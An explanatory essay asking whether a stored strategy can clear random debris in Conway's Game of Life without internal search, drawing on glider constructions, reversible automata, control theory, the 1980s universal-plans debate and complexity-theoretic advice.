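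A *universal constructor* in Life is a machine that has a recipe for every pattern that colliding gliders can produce. *Building arbitrary Life patterns in 15 gliders* compares it to a universal computer, which can run any program, however slowly. One common design works like this:

1. A stream of gliders travels along a single line. The gaps between the gliders are the recipe.
2. The stream hits a block called the *elbow*. Depending on the gaps, the collisions push the elbow further away, pull it closer or send a new glider off to the side.
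3. The new gliders fly one at a time to a target block in the building area. Each turns the target into a different arrangement of stable objects, and the next arrives after everything has settled. Enthusiasts call such a series a *slow salvo*.
4. Some patterns form only when many gliders collide at exactly the right moment from different directions. For these, the slow salvo first builds a set of stable objects that will turn into the required gliders when one last glider hits them.

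The method is old. According to *Miscellaneous topics in Conway's Game of Life*, enthusiasts were already writing about slow salvos in 1992.

The constructor gets no signal back from the building area. If a stray block is lying there, the gliders keep coming and build the wrong thing or set off an explosion. So the machine carries out a stored recipe without any search, but somebody has to find that recipe first. People compiled most of the recipes for the earliest self-constructing patterns by hand, which took a long time. *New Tools for Self-Construction* (2018), a post on Dave Greene's blog about Life engineering, describes a program by the mathematician Adam Goucher that replaced this work. The program searches for a recipe for any arrangement of stable objects, as long as they are not too close together and it can already make each one separately.

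Goucher needed the program for a machine that imitates a single Life cell. When the imitated cell switches off, the machine destroys itself and leaves nothing behind. If the cell has to switch on again, the neighbouring machines rebuild the missing one. From far enough away, a grid of these machines looks like ordinary Life running 2^36 (about 69 billion) times more slowly. The search for the recipes took place outside the grid, before step zero, which is one of the places Garrabrant's conjecture allows.

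### Any buildable pattern from 15 gliders

With a constructor like this, a longer recipe needs more gliders. In November 2022, enthusiasts finished a design that starts with a small fixed number of gliders, now 15, whatever pattern it is building. There are infinitely many patterns and only the gliders' starting positions can vary, so the distances between the gliders must contain the recipe.

An early version of the design is the easiest to follow. A spaceship (any pattern that travels) approaches the machinery from very far away. The machinery sends out a signal made of gliders, which bounces off the ship and comes back. A glider moves one cell diagonally every 4 steps, and this ship moves one cell every 12 steps on average. If the ship starts *D* cells away, then

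```
time until they meet      D / (1/4 + 1/12) = 3D steps
whole round trip          3D + 3D          = 6D steps
distance the ship moves   6D / 12          = D/2 cells
```

The ship is now half as far away, so the next round trip takes half as long. On each trip the machinery reads a 1 if the distance was odd and a 0 if it was even. A distance of 13 gives 1. Half of 13, rounded down, is 6, which gives 0, and then 3 and 1 each give 1. The designer can produce any string of bits by choosing the right starting distance. Eventually the ship crashes into the machinery, and the recipe ends.

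The first version, from June 2018, needed 329 gliders. In September 2020, Daniel Vargas proposed replacing almost all the machinery with four *switch engines*, which reduced the total to 17 gliders. Switch engines are small patterns that travel diagonally, fire gliders ahead of them and leave a trail of debris. One engine's distance encodes the recipe, another engine supplies the signal, and the other two run the construction from the side. Pavgran posted the first complete construction, which used 16 gliders, on 9 November 2022, and then reduced the number to 15 with help from dani.

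They tested the design on a counter from 1994 that displays decimal digits. The 15-glider recipe for it has 1,665,791 bits, of which only 58,173 describe the counter. About three-quarters of the bits build a more efficient construction arm, and most of the others build a second constructor and clear away debris. Each extra bit doubles the distance between the gliders, so the number of cells between them has more than 500,000 digits. Existing Life software can't run a pattern nearly that large, so in the demonstration the real mechanism read 28 bits and streams of spaceships fed in the rest.

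The design can clear up debris of unlimited extent. The switch engines' trails double in length with every bit, so no recipe could list the objects in them one by one. Instead, the constructor builds spaceships that delete a trail as they fly along it, and an absorber at the far end that destroys the ships when they arrive. This works because a trail repeats the same few objects. The debris is different where the signal hit the incoming engine, so the designers had to allow for those places separately. The design illustrates itaibn0's argument that one strategy can clean up any amount of debris if the debris has little variety.

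Flint's grid is too small to encode the recipe in a distance, since a distance of up to 10^30 cells can hold only about 100 bits. But the designer has plenty of gliders, and a recipe of a few million bits, written as an ordinary stream of them, would take up a tiny fraction of the corner's 10^40 cells.

### A spaceship one cell high

Some spaceships move by using a constructor to build a new copy of themselves ahead and erasing the old one. One of these begins as a single row of cells. LifeWiki's *Unidimensional spaceship* credits it to a forum member called Hippo.69, who completed it on 1 December 2025 after a collaboration that began in 2016. It is 3,707,300,605 cells long, with 30,555,709 of them on, and takes 133,076,755,768 steps to move two cells. By 31 March 2026 Hippo.69 had produced a fifth version, 544,434,677 cells long, which needs about 15.6 billion steps.

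The row consists almost entirely of blinkers. A spark at one point sets off a line of them, which burns like a fuse and gives off spaceships as it passes through blinkers at various spacings. The spaceships build a machine that reads the remaining blinkers as a tape. The tape holds the instructions for building a constructor, which rebuilds the row two cells further along.

In the online discussion *1D Conway's Life glider found, 3.7B cells long* (nooks, 2025), a commenter copied an explanation from the forum. A row of cells is its own mirror image, and Life's rules preserve that symmetry, so everything above the row is mirrored below it. The ship's construction arms therefore cannot build anything new on the row itself and can only alter what is already there, for instance by shifting blinkers. The ship uses four arms in turn. The second builds the third, which cleans up the western side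 and builds the fourth. The fourth cleans up the eastern side and removes the tape reader.

All this happens without any part of the ship comparing two courses of action. But both the ship and the 15-glider machine need an otherwise empty grid, and a single block in the wrong place could ruin either.

### A stable pattern that gliders cannot build

A universal constructor can build only the patterns that gliders can make. In 1972 Conway offered $50 to anyone who could settle whether some stable pattern has no possible predecessor except itself, ignoring any live cells further away that die out. Salo and Törmä answered one version of this question in January 2022 with their 22-by-28-cell patch, which a controller could preserve but not create. According to LifeWiki's *Unique father problem*, the patch fits inside a stable pattern of 26 by 32 cells, 374 of them live.

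No collision of gliders can produce that pattern, because the patch would already have to be there at step zero, when there were only gliders.

Salo and Törmä found the patch with a *SAT solver*, a program that finds a way to satisfy a list of yes-or-no conditions or proves that none exists. They used it to search for repeating patterns that, when they fill the whole grid, can only have come from themselves. They then checked whether a finite piece of one would have the same property. Other enthusiasts have since found smaller examples, and by April 2025 the smallest known was a stable pattern with 154 on cells.

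### Firing gliders into debris

Around 2014 a forum member called itaibn, apparently the same person as itaibn0, deliberately damaged a large pattern that builds glider guns while simulating it. The resulting chaos destroyed most of the guns. One survived with debris in front of it, and its gliders gradually cut a path to open space. In *Life inside the game of life*, itaibn suggested that a machine might reproduce inside random debris in this way, by shooting a long, narrow path and then building something at the other end.

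Another member warned about "crystals", regular growths that sometimes form where gliders strike and that creep back towards the gun. In a first test by hand, itaibn saw many crystals, but other debris eventually broke them up. Chaos reached the source of the gliders twice before the stream got through, after clearing about 460 cells. Larger spaceships did not seem able to make paths.

Next, itaibn wrote a script that filled a long diagonal strip with random cells, ran it until the debris settled, and then fired gliders from one spot at fixed intervals. Intervals of 200 and 1,000 steps cleared a path. Intervals of 30 and 100 seemed not to, and itaibn came to believe odd intervals do not work either. Some paths reached 10,000 cells, about the length of the strip in the script itaibn posted. These were informal experiments without statistical tests, and a path could grow or shrink by hundreds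 of cells by chance.

When gliders were sent 200 steps apart, lengthening the path by one diagonal cell took about 20 gliders, or 4,000 steps. At that rate, a path across Flint's grid would take about 4 × 10^33 steps, far fewer than the 10^60 available. The main difficulty is that some debris, known as eaters, absorbs gliders and is unchanged afterwards. From published counts of the objects in ash, itaibn had estimated that a path could reach 2.6 million cells before an eater blocked it, but after seeing several blocked paths called this "clearly a vast overestimate". A common object called a beacon, which flips between two shapes, can absorb any stream with a fixed interval, though an irregular stream ought to destroy it.

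A path as wide as one glider also leaves little room to build. At first itaibn thought one could widen a path by firing 1,000 gliders along one line, then 1,000 along a line one cell over, and repeating. In January 2015, after more experiments, itaibn added a note that the method did not work. A machine made almost entirely of narrow paths, with a small logic gate wherever two crossed, might work because it would need to clear only enough space for one gate at a time. Nobody in the thread built such a machine.

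In the comments on Flint's essay, Oscar Cunningham described trying to clear a wide path. He slowly fired gliders into ash along twenty adjacent lines, hoping that each collision would on average destroy more ash than it created. Instead, the collisions created more than they destroyed, and a "stalagmite of ash" grew back towards the source. JenniferRM, the commenter who doubted that a general "cleaning ray" exists, had seen the same thing with glider guns. These results do not contradict itaibn's, because a glider on a narrow path only has to get past what lies in its way, and debris thrown to the side matters only if it falls back onto the path. In a wide corridor, most of that debris lands on ground that other gliders still have to clear.

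Dave Greene, who has organised several of the largest Life construction projects, reported "a really significant amount of progress" in the year after Flint's essay and pointed to experiments from October 2021. Greene considered the technology not fully proven but much more likely to work than it had seemed a year earlier. It would never be foolproof, but Greene thought it might be reliable enough for a "Very Very Slow Huge-Smiley-Face Constructor" to succeed 99% of the time, the threshold in Flint's main text.

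Enthusiasts were still looking for better ways to clear ash in the summer of 2026. A participant in the forum thread *Construction Challenges and Ideas* reported that someone called PK22, while searching for groups of spaceships that would clear ash, had found that a block can absorb two different spaceships that arrive together. Others in the thread used this reaction to build compact oscillators. It also makes that pair of spaceships poorly suited to clearing ash, because blocks are among the most common objects in ash.

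### Testing one cell at a time

A cleaner might do better if it checked its results. Greene sketched one in January 2009, in reply to questions about debris that Dmitry Shintyakov had asked in *Ash* (2008). The machine would sit behind a screen of blocks that absorb stray gliders and set off a small reaction at the nearest cell to be cleared. If the cell was empty, the reaction would send back an "all clear" signal, and the machine would go on to the next cell. If no signal returned, the reaction must have hit something and might have left an unknown amount of new ash. The machine would then repair the screen if necessary and start again from the first cell.

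The reaction has to destroy most common objects cleanly, in whatever position it meets them. Greene called the existence of such a reaction "a matter of wild speculation". He also expected the machine to get stuck before long on an object that absorbed the test reaction without changing. To deal with that, the machine could count its failures and switch to a different reaction after several in a row.

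In switching reactions, the machine would be trying them on the actual debris, much as Shannon's maze machines tried passages, though this may look like a search. If it worked through a fixed list in a fixed order, it would have a stored strategy with a feedback rule for when to move on. It would be an optimiser in the 2019 sense only if it compared the reactions internally before choosing one.

Any plan that relies on sensing faces a serious objection. Flint had acknowledged that a sensor would disturb whatever it observed, and one commenter argued that in ash the disturbance usually creates more ash. Nobody can predict how far the disturbance will spread, and the active area sends gliders back towards the machine. By the time a signal returns, the object that produced it may be gone. People can look at a house of cards without knocking it over because light barely pushes on the cards. The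 commenter wrote that Life has no equivalent of "low energy physics" and concluded that the problem of clearing a large area of random ash is insoluble.

This objection is a bigger problem for a planner than for Greene's cleaner. A planner needs information about what is in the ash to compare ways of removing it, and its probes keep making that information out of date. The cleaner only has to detect whether a cell is empty now. A reply in itaibn's thread made the related point that if a rare object causes a big explosion, it at least turns into ordinary ash, which is more likely to consist of things the cleaner can handle on its next attempt.

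The same reply expressed doubt that any reaction could stop new explosions from undoing the progress. It also pointed out that someone could design debris that sends back a false "all clear", so that the machine would start building on space that was still occupied. Random ash could also produce a false signal by accident.

Greene did not think that a self-copying cleaner had to be reliable. It needed only "a better-than-even chance" of copying itself into the ash. Suppose that each attempt either succeeds, leaving two machines, or goes wrong and destroys the only one. If *p* is the chance of success, each machine leaves 2*p* machines on average, which is more than one as long as *p* is above a half. Numbers then tend to grow, although any particular family of machines can still die out. The chance *q* that it does so satisfies

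```
q = (1 − p) + p·q²     so, for p above 1/2,     q = (1 − p)/p
```

because either the first attempt fails, or it succeeds and both resulting families die out later. At a success rate of 60%, a single machine's family has a two-in-three chance of dying out, which would fail Flint's test badly. But twelve machines working independently would all fail less than 1% of the time, and at a success rate of 51% it would take 116 of them. The corner has room for far more. The calculation assumes that one machine's explosion does not damage the others, which might not hold in a crowded corner, and that there is always fresh ground to copy into. It also covers only spreading. The machines would have to draw the face afterwards.

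Greene also noted that if a self-copying cleaner is possible, some already exist at step zero on an infinite random grid, because such a grid contains every finite pattern somewhere. These cleaners might end up dominating the grid. A strategy for controlling debris could therefore arise there without a designer.

Another participant in itaibn's thread thought that even a successful machine of this kind would be unlike a living thing, because it would clear the junk away and then reproduce in uniform empty space, whereas living things use the structure in their non-living surroundings.

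### Rules that never lose information

Some of the difficulty may be specific to Life. A participant in itaibn's thread reported that a random stream of gliders can clear debris in a different automaton, where an off cell turns on if three or five of its neighbours are on, and an on cell stays on if three, four or seven of its neighbours are on. In other automata the task is impossible for a more basic reason.

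Christiano pointed out that reversible laws never merge two states, which is a severe restriction. For example, in a reversible world of 12 cells, a designer sets 2 cells and the other 10 are random. The 1,024 possible starting states must lead to 1,024 different final states. The designer wants 10 particular cells to show a certain picture at the end. Only 4 final states contain that picture, one for each way of setting the remaining 2 cells. The picture can therefore appear in at most 4 of the 1,024 cases, whatever starting values the designer chooses.

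In general, if the designer chooses *k* cells and wants to fix *m* cells at the end, then

```
chance of success ≤ 2^(k − m)
```

The designer can reliably control the final state of only about as many cells as they chose at the start. In a reversible version of Flint's problem, that would be 10^40 cells out of 10^60. The chance of producing the target picture would be practically zero, even if a tenth of it could be wrong. This limit is the same whether the corner contains an AI or a simple machine, because the counting does not depend on what happens between the initial and final states.

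Empty space avoids the limit, as Christiano recognised. A cell the designer knows to be off is as useful as one they chose, because it doesn't add to the number of possible starting states.

Critters, the reversible automaton that Cunningham suggested, shows the difference that empty space makes. Tommaso Toffoli and Norman Margolus devised it in the 1980s. It divides the grid into blocks of two by two cells and updates each block according to how many of its cells are on:

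- With two cells on, nothing changes.
- With none, one or four on, every cell switches.
- With three on, every cell switches and the block then turns through 180 degrees.

For the next step, the block boundaries shift one cell diagonally so that neighbouring blocks can affect each other. Each of the 16 possible blocks leads to a different block, so the automaton can be run backwards. On a finite grid, the number of on cells after a step equals the number of off cells before it, so the number of on cells returns to its original value after two steps. A machine in Critters therefore cannot delete debris and can only move or rearrange it.

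A Critters grid that starts completely random stays random forever. It never settles into ash, so a stored strategy has no small set of familiar objects to exploit. If only a central patch is random and everything around it is off, small gliders escape from the patch and collide outside it, and the grid looks much more like Life.

### Surroundings that can do anything to a region

Vanessa Kosoy thought that Life was not the best place to ask Flint's question and pointed to *physical universality*, a property the physicist Dominik Janzing defined in 2010. An automaton is physically universal if, for any finite region and any rule for changing its contents, some initial arrangement of the surroundings makes the region change according to that rule after a certain number of steps, whatever the region contained at the start. The rule could be "replace whatever is there with a smiley face" or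 "turn the contents upside down".

Life is not physically universal. If two grids differ only in the middle cell of an otherwise empty five-by-five square, the live cell in one grid dies at the first step without switching any others on, and the grids are identical from then on. No surroundings can make a region containing that square end up different in the two cases, although physical universality would require this for many transformations of the region.

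Janzing left open whether any physically universal automaton exists. Luke Schaeffer constructed one in two dimensions in 2014, and Salo and Törmä later built a one-dimensional version. In Schaeffer's automaton, cells that are on behave like particles that move diagonally and sometimes collide. If the space around a region is empty, every particle in the region eventually leaves. Suitable surroundings can catch the particles, compute what the region should contain and send in new particles to put it there. Because the automaton is reversible, the information about the old contents is preserved in the surroundings.

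Physical universality is nearly the reverse of Flint's problem, because the designer chooses everything in the unlimited space outside a finite region, and only the region is unknown. In a reversible automaton, the counting limit allows this kind of control but not Flint's, so physical universality does not make Flint's task possible.

A physically universal automaton avoids one of the obstacles to clearing debris in Life. For any piece of debris, some probe can detect it and some arrangement of its surroundings can remove it. Otherwise, there would be a transformation of a region containing the debris that no surroundings could carry out.

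The surroundings are a stored strategy in the sense that the designer fixes them without seeing the region. Whether they also have to search depends on the rule. If the rule is "replace everything with a smiley face", the surroundings can send in the same particles every time, once the old ones are gone. If the rule is "replace a drawing of a maze with the shortest way out", the surroundings must contain either an answer for every maze that could fit in the region or a procedure for finding the answer, and that procedure might well compare routes.

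## How many situations a stored strategy can cover

Shannon's relay machines solved five-by-five mazes. A maze of that size has 40 possible inner walls, which allow 2^40, or about a trillion, layouts. One large hard disk could hold a route for every solvable layout. A ten-by-ten maze has 180 possible inner walls and about 1.5 × 10^54 layouts, far too many to store routes for in any memory on Earth. Stored routes can therefore cover only small mazes, unless the large ones share something that lets one answer work for many of them.

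### Matching responses to disturbances

W. Ross Ashby, who later proved the good regulator theorem with Roger Conant, studied this problem in the 1950s. He used *variety* to mean the number of distinguishable situations a system has to handle. It is often measured in bits, so eight situations make three bits. Under his law of requisite variety, as described in the online cybernetics reference Principia Cybernetica Web, a regulator needs at least as much variety as the system it regulates.

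For example, suppose that something knocks a dial to one of eight positions, and a regulator then turns it. If the regulator can turn the dial by any number of places, it can always bring it back to zero. If it can only leave the dial alone or turn it by four places, the best it can do is to confine the dial to four positions. The reason is that any one action takes different starting positions to different final positions. With two actions, at most two starting positions can end up in the same place, so eight of them need at least four places to go. In bits:

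```
variety of outcomes ≥ variety of disturbances − variety of responses
        2           ≥            3            −          1
```

The law concerns only the number of responses the regulator has, not how the regulator chooses among them. A table with eight rows would satisfy it, as would a formula that subtracts the dial's reading from eight, or a program that simulates all eight turns and picks the best.

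The law also assumes that one action never brings two disturbances to the same outcome. A dial with a spring that always pulls it back to zero needs no regulator. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* calls this kind of passive help *buffering* and gives the example of a bacterium that can only increase or decrease its random movement. These two actions are normally enough for it to find food and escape poisons in a quite complex environment.

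Conway's rules often turn different states into the same one, as when an eater absorbs a glider. The number of responses a machine in Life needs therefore depends on how many arrangements of debris a single sequence of gliders can clear, and it can be smaller than the number of arrangements the machine may meet.

### What a sensor can add

A regulator with plenty of responses still has to know which one to use. In control theory, an *open-loop* controller acts without looking at the system, and a *closed-loop* controller acts on a measurement. In 2000 Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, compared how far each could reduce a system's entropy, or uncertainty in bits. They proved that

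```
ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C)
```

Here ΔH_closed is the entropy reduction that a closed-loop controller achieves, and ΔH_open is the largest reduction possible without measuring the system. I(X;C) is the *mutual information* between the system's state X and the controller's state C, or how many bits the controller learns about the system by measuring it. Each bit learned allows at most one more bit of entropy reduction.

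Their simplest example is a system that is either 0 or 1 and a controller that can flip it or leave it alone. If both states are equally likely, the uncertainty is one bit. The controller can't reduce this uncertainty without seeing the state, because flipping an unknown bit leaves it unknown. If it can see the state, it can flip every 1 and always end with 0, so one bit of sensing removes one bit of uncertainty. A sensor that is right 90% of the time supplies about 0.53 bits. The system then ends in state 0 in 90% of cases, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. If the controller could also set the system to 0 whatever its state, it would need no sensor.

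The baseline in the inequality, ΔH_open, is the most uncertainty that a blind action could remove from *any* starting distribution, not just the one the machine faces. Suppose a machine in Life faces one of four equally likely clumps of debris, so its uncertainty is two bits. One salvo of gliders clears clumps 1 and 2 and leaves the others unchanged, and another clears only 3 and 4. Firing either salvo blindly leaves 1.5 bits of uncertainty, a reduction of half a bit. A sensor that tells the machine which pair the clump belongs to supplies one bit and lets it always clear the ground, a reduction of two bits. The sensor therefore improves the result by 1.5 bits, more than the one bit it supplies. This is consistent with the theorem because the first salvo would remove one bit blindly if only clumps 1 and 2 ever occurred, with equal probability. Adding the sensor's one bit to that baseline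 gives a limit of two bits, which the machine reaches.

The machine could also fire both salvos one after the other. If a salvo does no harm when it has nothing to hit, this clears all four clumps without a sensor. Gurkenglas's plan to flood the debris with gliders repeatedly before sensing anything relies on the same idea. The inequality covers a single step of control, and *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) calls the known version for several steps "very weak". That version shows only that some strategy has an advantage no greater than the total information from all the measurements. Other strategies may exceed this total, because the total leaves out what a controller remembers from earlier measurements.

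In some systems, every available action makes the system's state less certain. Touchette and Lloyd considered a chaotic equation in which small differences grow at each step, and a controller that can only nudge it slightly. If an uncertainty doubles with each step, the controller must take in at least one bit of information per step to stop it from growing. A list of nudges written beforehand cannot control such a system for long, however well it is chosen. Active debris in Life is also sensitive to small differences, but it eventually settles, which removes much of the uncertainty.

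A machine that always ended up wrecked in the same way would have removed plenty of uncertainty without succeeding. Touchette and Lloyd treat the ability to limit entropy as a prerequisite for control. Their inequality gives the minimum information a controller must sense to reduce entropy by a given amount more than blind action can. But a lookup table with two rows can use one bit from a sensor as easily as a planner can, so any case for internal search has to rest on how large the table would need to be.

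### Flint's corner as a memory

To estimate roughly how large a table Flint's designer could use, suppose the designer uses all of the corner's 10^40 bits to store one response for every possible square patch of debris.

| Patch | Possible patterns | Room for each response |
|---|---|---|
| 10 by 10 | 2^100, about 1.3 × 10^30 | about 8 billion cells |
| 11 by 11 | 2^121, about 2.7 × 10^36 | about 3,800 cells |
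| 12 by 12 | 2^144, about 2.2 × 10^43 | less than one cell |

An entry of 3,800 bits could give the timing and path of about a hundred gliders, at nearly 40 bits each. So the entries in a list for all 11-by-11 patches might be just long enough to be useful, but a list for all 12-by-12 patches cannot fit in the corner.

Changing the assumptions makes little difference to the patch size. Memory in Life actually takes far more than one cell per bit, but even if each bit needed a million cells, the corner could still cover every 10-by-10 patch. If the memory filled Flint's whole grid instead of the corner, leaving nowhere to draw the face, it could cover every 14-by-14 patch. That is 10^20 times as much memory, but it lengthens each side of the patch by only three cells.

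Most of these patterns will never turn up in ash, however, because only about 2.87% of its cells are on. If each cell were on with that probability, independently of the others, its uncertainty would be

```
−0.0287 × log₂ 0.0287 − 0.9713 × log₂ 0.9713 ≈ 0.19 bits
```

The true figure must be lower, because the on cells come in blocks, blinkers and other familiar clumps. At 0.19 bits per cell, a 25-by-25 patch has about 117 bits of uncertainty, so there are roughly 2^117 typical patterns. A list of these would fit in the corner with about 45,000 cells for each response. At 26 by 26, each response would get only about 60 cells, and at 27 by 27 the list would no longer fit. Knowing what ash looks like therefore lets the designer cover about five times the area.

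A list of typical patches would have no entry for a patch that was much more crowded than average or that contained a rare object. The grid has about 1.6 × 10^57 patches of 25 by 25, so if one in a trillion was missing from the list, the machine would meet more than 10^45 patches that it had no response for. It could leave those patches alone if they stayed quiet, since Flint's test allows some errors, but it would need a general way of containing any that exploded.

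Such a list would also be slow to use. If one machine dealt with the grid's 11-by-11 patches one after another, the 10^60 steps would allow about 120 steps for each patch, but a signal needs 10^20 steps to cross a memory as wide as the corner. Many machines would have to work at once, and they could not all carry the list, because each copy is as big as the corner. A rule small enough to copy everywhere would suit the task much better, even if applying it took some computing.

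### The dispute over universal plans

AI researchers argued about tables like this in the late 1980s. Robot control programs usually worked out a sequence of actions from a known starting state to a goal, and the sequence became useless if something unexpected happened. *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments* (Schoppers, 1987) proposed specifying a reaction for every situation that might arise. The robot would look at its surroundings, carry out the reaction for that situation, and look again. A planning program would construct this *universal plan* automatically before the robot started. The robot could cope even with sabotage, because the plan made no assumption about what would happen next.

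In 1989 Ginsberg, in *Universal Planning*, argued that universal plans would be too big. He defined a universal plan as any function from possible situations to actions, and supposed that an electronic circuit had to compute it. A robot with *n* sensors that each read 0 or 1 can find itself in 2^*n* situations, provided that every combination of readings can occur. If the robot has *a* actions, each of which it either takes or does not take, then

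```
number of universal plans              (2^a)^(2^n)
number of circuits with g gates        at most 16^g × (g + n)^(2g + a)
```

Each two-input gate can be one of 16 types, and a circuit with *g* gates and *a* actions has 2*g* + *a* connections, each of which can come from any gate or sensor. For a robot with 20 sensors and one action, there are 2^1,048,576 universal plans. Only at about 31,000 gates are there as many possible circuits as plans, and circuits with 30,000 gates could carry out fewer than one plan in 2^36,000. With 40 sensors, the typical plan needs about 15 billion gates. Rounding the action, such as moving 1.5 inches instead of 1.6, does not help much, because the same problem arises even when the circuit only decides whether to act.

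Ginsberg's example was a robot that has to stack nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake", a task with more than 9!, or 362,880, possible situations. He also considered Schoppers's example of a baby who keeps moving the blocks, which Schoppers had used to show why a robot should prepare for surprises. If the baby moves the first block twice, a person may carry two blocks at once or lock the baby in the bathroom instead of putting the block back a third time. The best decision depends on where the baby is and even on whose baby it is. Ginsberg saw no reason to think that a compact plan could cover all this, so in his view a robot would have to look and then think before it acted.

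Ginsberg's conclusion was narrower than his subtitle, which called universal planning "an (almost) universally bad idea". He did not deny that one could plan for all reasonably likely situations, or even for "all the vaguely likely ones". He also accepted approximate plans for tasks such as walking or playing a video game. Such a plan cannot improve its choice by taking more time, and he suggested that this ability separates cognitive from non-cognitive behaviour.

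Chapman (1989) replied in the same issue of the magazine with *Penguins Can Make Cake*. His main objection was that the counting argument applies to almost any function of many inputs, not just to plans. If it ruled out plans because they need enormous circuits, it would equally prove that vision is impossible, because an image has so many pixels. People and machines can see because images have structure. Many theoretically possible inputs never occur, and the rest fall into groups that a system can treat alike.

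Ginsberg himself had noticed that his argument seems to show that planning is impossible too, since a computer that runs a planning program is also a collection of gates. He answered that people evidently do solve problems by figuring out what to do, and that this works because the world behaves predictably. But a predictable world may also have a compact universal plan. Chapman is right on this point, because the counting argument gives no reason to prefer a planner to a stored strategy.

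Chapman then wrote a program for the fruitcake problem in a day. Blockhead, as he called it, copies any stack of lettered blocks, and he showed it working with 45 blocks, which have 45!, or about 10^56, configurations. Its central part is a circuit of 152 gates. The rest is a visual system that can place a few markers on the scene, move them around and report what is under them. Blockhead works as follows:

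1. It puts a marker on any block, moves the marker down to the table, and then moves it right as far as it will go. This finds the bottom of the stack to copy.
2. It looks for another block with the same letter and marks it.
3. If anything is on top of that block, it moves the uppermost piece to the table and checks again.
4. When the block is clear, it adds the block to the copy.
5. It moves the first marker up by one block. If the marker is over empty space, the copy is finished. Otherwise Blockhead goes back to step 2.

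The program has no model of the scene and never compares two moves. It treats an enormous number of configurations alike because it does not matter which blocks are in the way if they are all going to the table. The positions of the markers also give it a small memory, so it can act differently even when its sensor readings are the same. Ginsberg's definition excluded such memory because it allowed a plan to depend only on the present readings.

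However, the 152 gates do not include the visual system, which can find a block with a given letter anywhere in the scene. Ginsberg had criticised Nils Nilsson for solving a similar problem with sensors that reported which block to move first, which left little for the rest of the system to compute. Chapman argued that his markers are general-purpose and that there is evidence that human vision uses something like them. He considered them realistic apart from the ability to recognise letters. This seems fair, but Chapman also admitted that Blockhead reads the positions of the blocks directly from the simulation instead of from an image.

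Ginsberg still has the stronger argument that one easy task proves little about others. A task may have structure that a stored strategy can exploit, but someone has to show that it does. In chess, moving one piece by a single square can change which move is best. Chapman acknowledged that many tasks require people to make and use plans, and that Pengi, a more ambitious program than his Blockhead, could not deal with certain kinds of novel situation.

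Schoppers's reply, *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (1989), took a middle position by presenting universal plans as a *cache*, a store of ready-made results that saves the time needed to work them out again. On this view, the question is how much space to use to save how much time. Ginsberg (1989), in *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers*, welcomed the distinction between a pure reactive plan, which specifies an action for every situation, and a cache, which covers only some situations and mainly stores the results of earlier planning. He thought that he, Chapman and Schoppers all accepted this distinction.

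Five years later, Schoppers (1994) answered the counting argument more directly in *Estimating Reaction Plan Size*, rejecting the assumption that every combination of sensor readings can occur and counting only the possible states of the world. For *w* states, an average plan should then grow in proportion to *w*/log *w*, which is still enormous. But a world of *N* blocks has about *N*^*N* states, while the universal plans that Schoppers's method produced for it grew only as *N*^3. For nine blocks, these figures are 387 million and 729, apart from constant factors. Schoppers attributed the slower growth to variables. A rule such as "if *x* is on top of the block you need, move *x*" contains a blank that the robot fills in when it looks at the table, so one rule covers every block.

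The same device would shrink the table in Flint's corner. A typical 25-by-25 patch of ash has about 18 on cells, or roughly four common objects. Storing a response for each patch would take some 2^117 entries, but storing one for each kind of object, with a blank for its position, might take a few dozen. This is what itaibn0's premise about low variety means in practice. It holds only if the machine can clear objects one at a time without scattering new debris over their neighbours, which proved difficult in the experiments with gliders.

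### Adding twenty numbers

A lookup table can fail even at a task children learn in school. *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (Levesque, 2009) imagines a person in a room who cannot add but has a book. Each message that arrives contains twenty ten-digit numbers. The book has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, and so on for twenty levels. The person uses the first number to pick a chapter, the second to pick a section, and so on, then copies out the number printed there, which is the correct sum.

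Levesque agreed that this person would not be adding. But the book would need 10^200 entries, and he put the number of atoms in the universe at about 10^100. (The usual estimate for the observable universe is nearer 10^80, which strengthens his point.) He estimated that in 2009 nobody could store more than about 10^20 numbers, which is enough for the sums of just two ten-digit numbers. Storing part of the book would not help, because with 10^20 of the 10^200 entries, the chance that a random list is among them is practically zero. By the same arithmetic, Flint's corner could hold the sums of any three ten-digit numbers but not of any four.

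Another book explains in a few pages how to add twenty ten-digit numbers. It contains a table of 100 entries giving the sum of every two digits, and instructions for working through the numbers column by column and carrying the remainder to the left. The procedure takes 600 lookups, three for each of the twenty digits in each of the ten columns. Levesque maintained that someone who memorised this book really would know how to add.

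Levesque was responding to the philosopher John Searle, who had imagined a man answering questions in Chinese by following a book without understanding a word. Levesque argued that if no book could let someone add twenty numbers without understanding addition, nobody should assume that a book could let someone hold a conversation without understanding the language. Ned Block's conversation machine has the same problem. Block only needed the machine to be logically possible, but a designer with limited space needs one that fits in that space.

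Levesque's argument shows that a system handling enough different inputs must break them into parts and work on those parts. Neither this argument nor Harwood's case against lookup tables shows that the system must search. Addition, like copying a stack of blocks, can be done by a short procedure without search, because each digit of the sum follows directly from the digits above it.

### Advice prepared beforehand

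Some problems appear to have no quick general method of solution. A thief may have no better way to open a combination lock than to try the combinations, although anyone can check a proposed combination in a second. This raises the question of whether somebody with unlimited time could prepare something in advance that made such problems easy. Schoppers (1989), in *Representation and automatic synthesis of reaction plans*, described the rules that a planner adds to a universal plan as "advice" for the program that carries it out. Complexity theory, which studies how the time and memory needed to solve problems grow with their size, uses the same word for a precise version of this prepared help.

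A problem belongs to the class *P/poly* if a fast machine can solve it with a short piece of advice for each input length:

```
For every length n there is an advice string A(n), no longer than p(n),
such that for every input x of length n,
the machine, given x and A(n), quickly finds the right answer.
```

"Short" and "quickly" mean that the advice's length and the running time grow at most polynomially with the input length *n*, like *n*^2 or *n*^3 rather than 2^*n*. For 144 sensor readings, *n*^3 is about 3 million, while 2^144 is about 2 × 10^43. The advice may depend on the length of the input but not on the input itself, much as Flint's designer knows the size of the grid but not what is in it. The advice may take any amount of time to find, and may even be something that no program could compute. For example, if a problem has only one question of each length, a single bit of advice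 can give the answer, however hard the question is. P/poly therefore describes what a small, fast machine could do after the best possible preparation.

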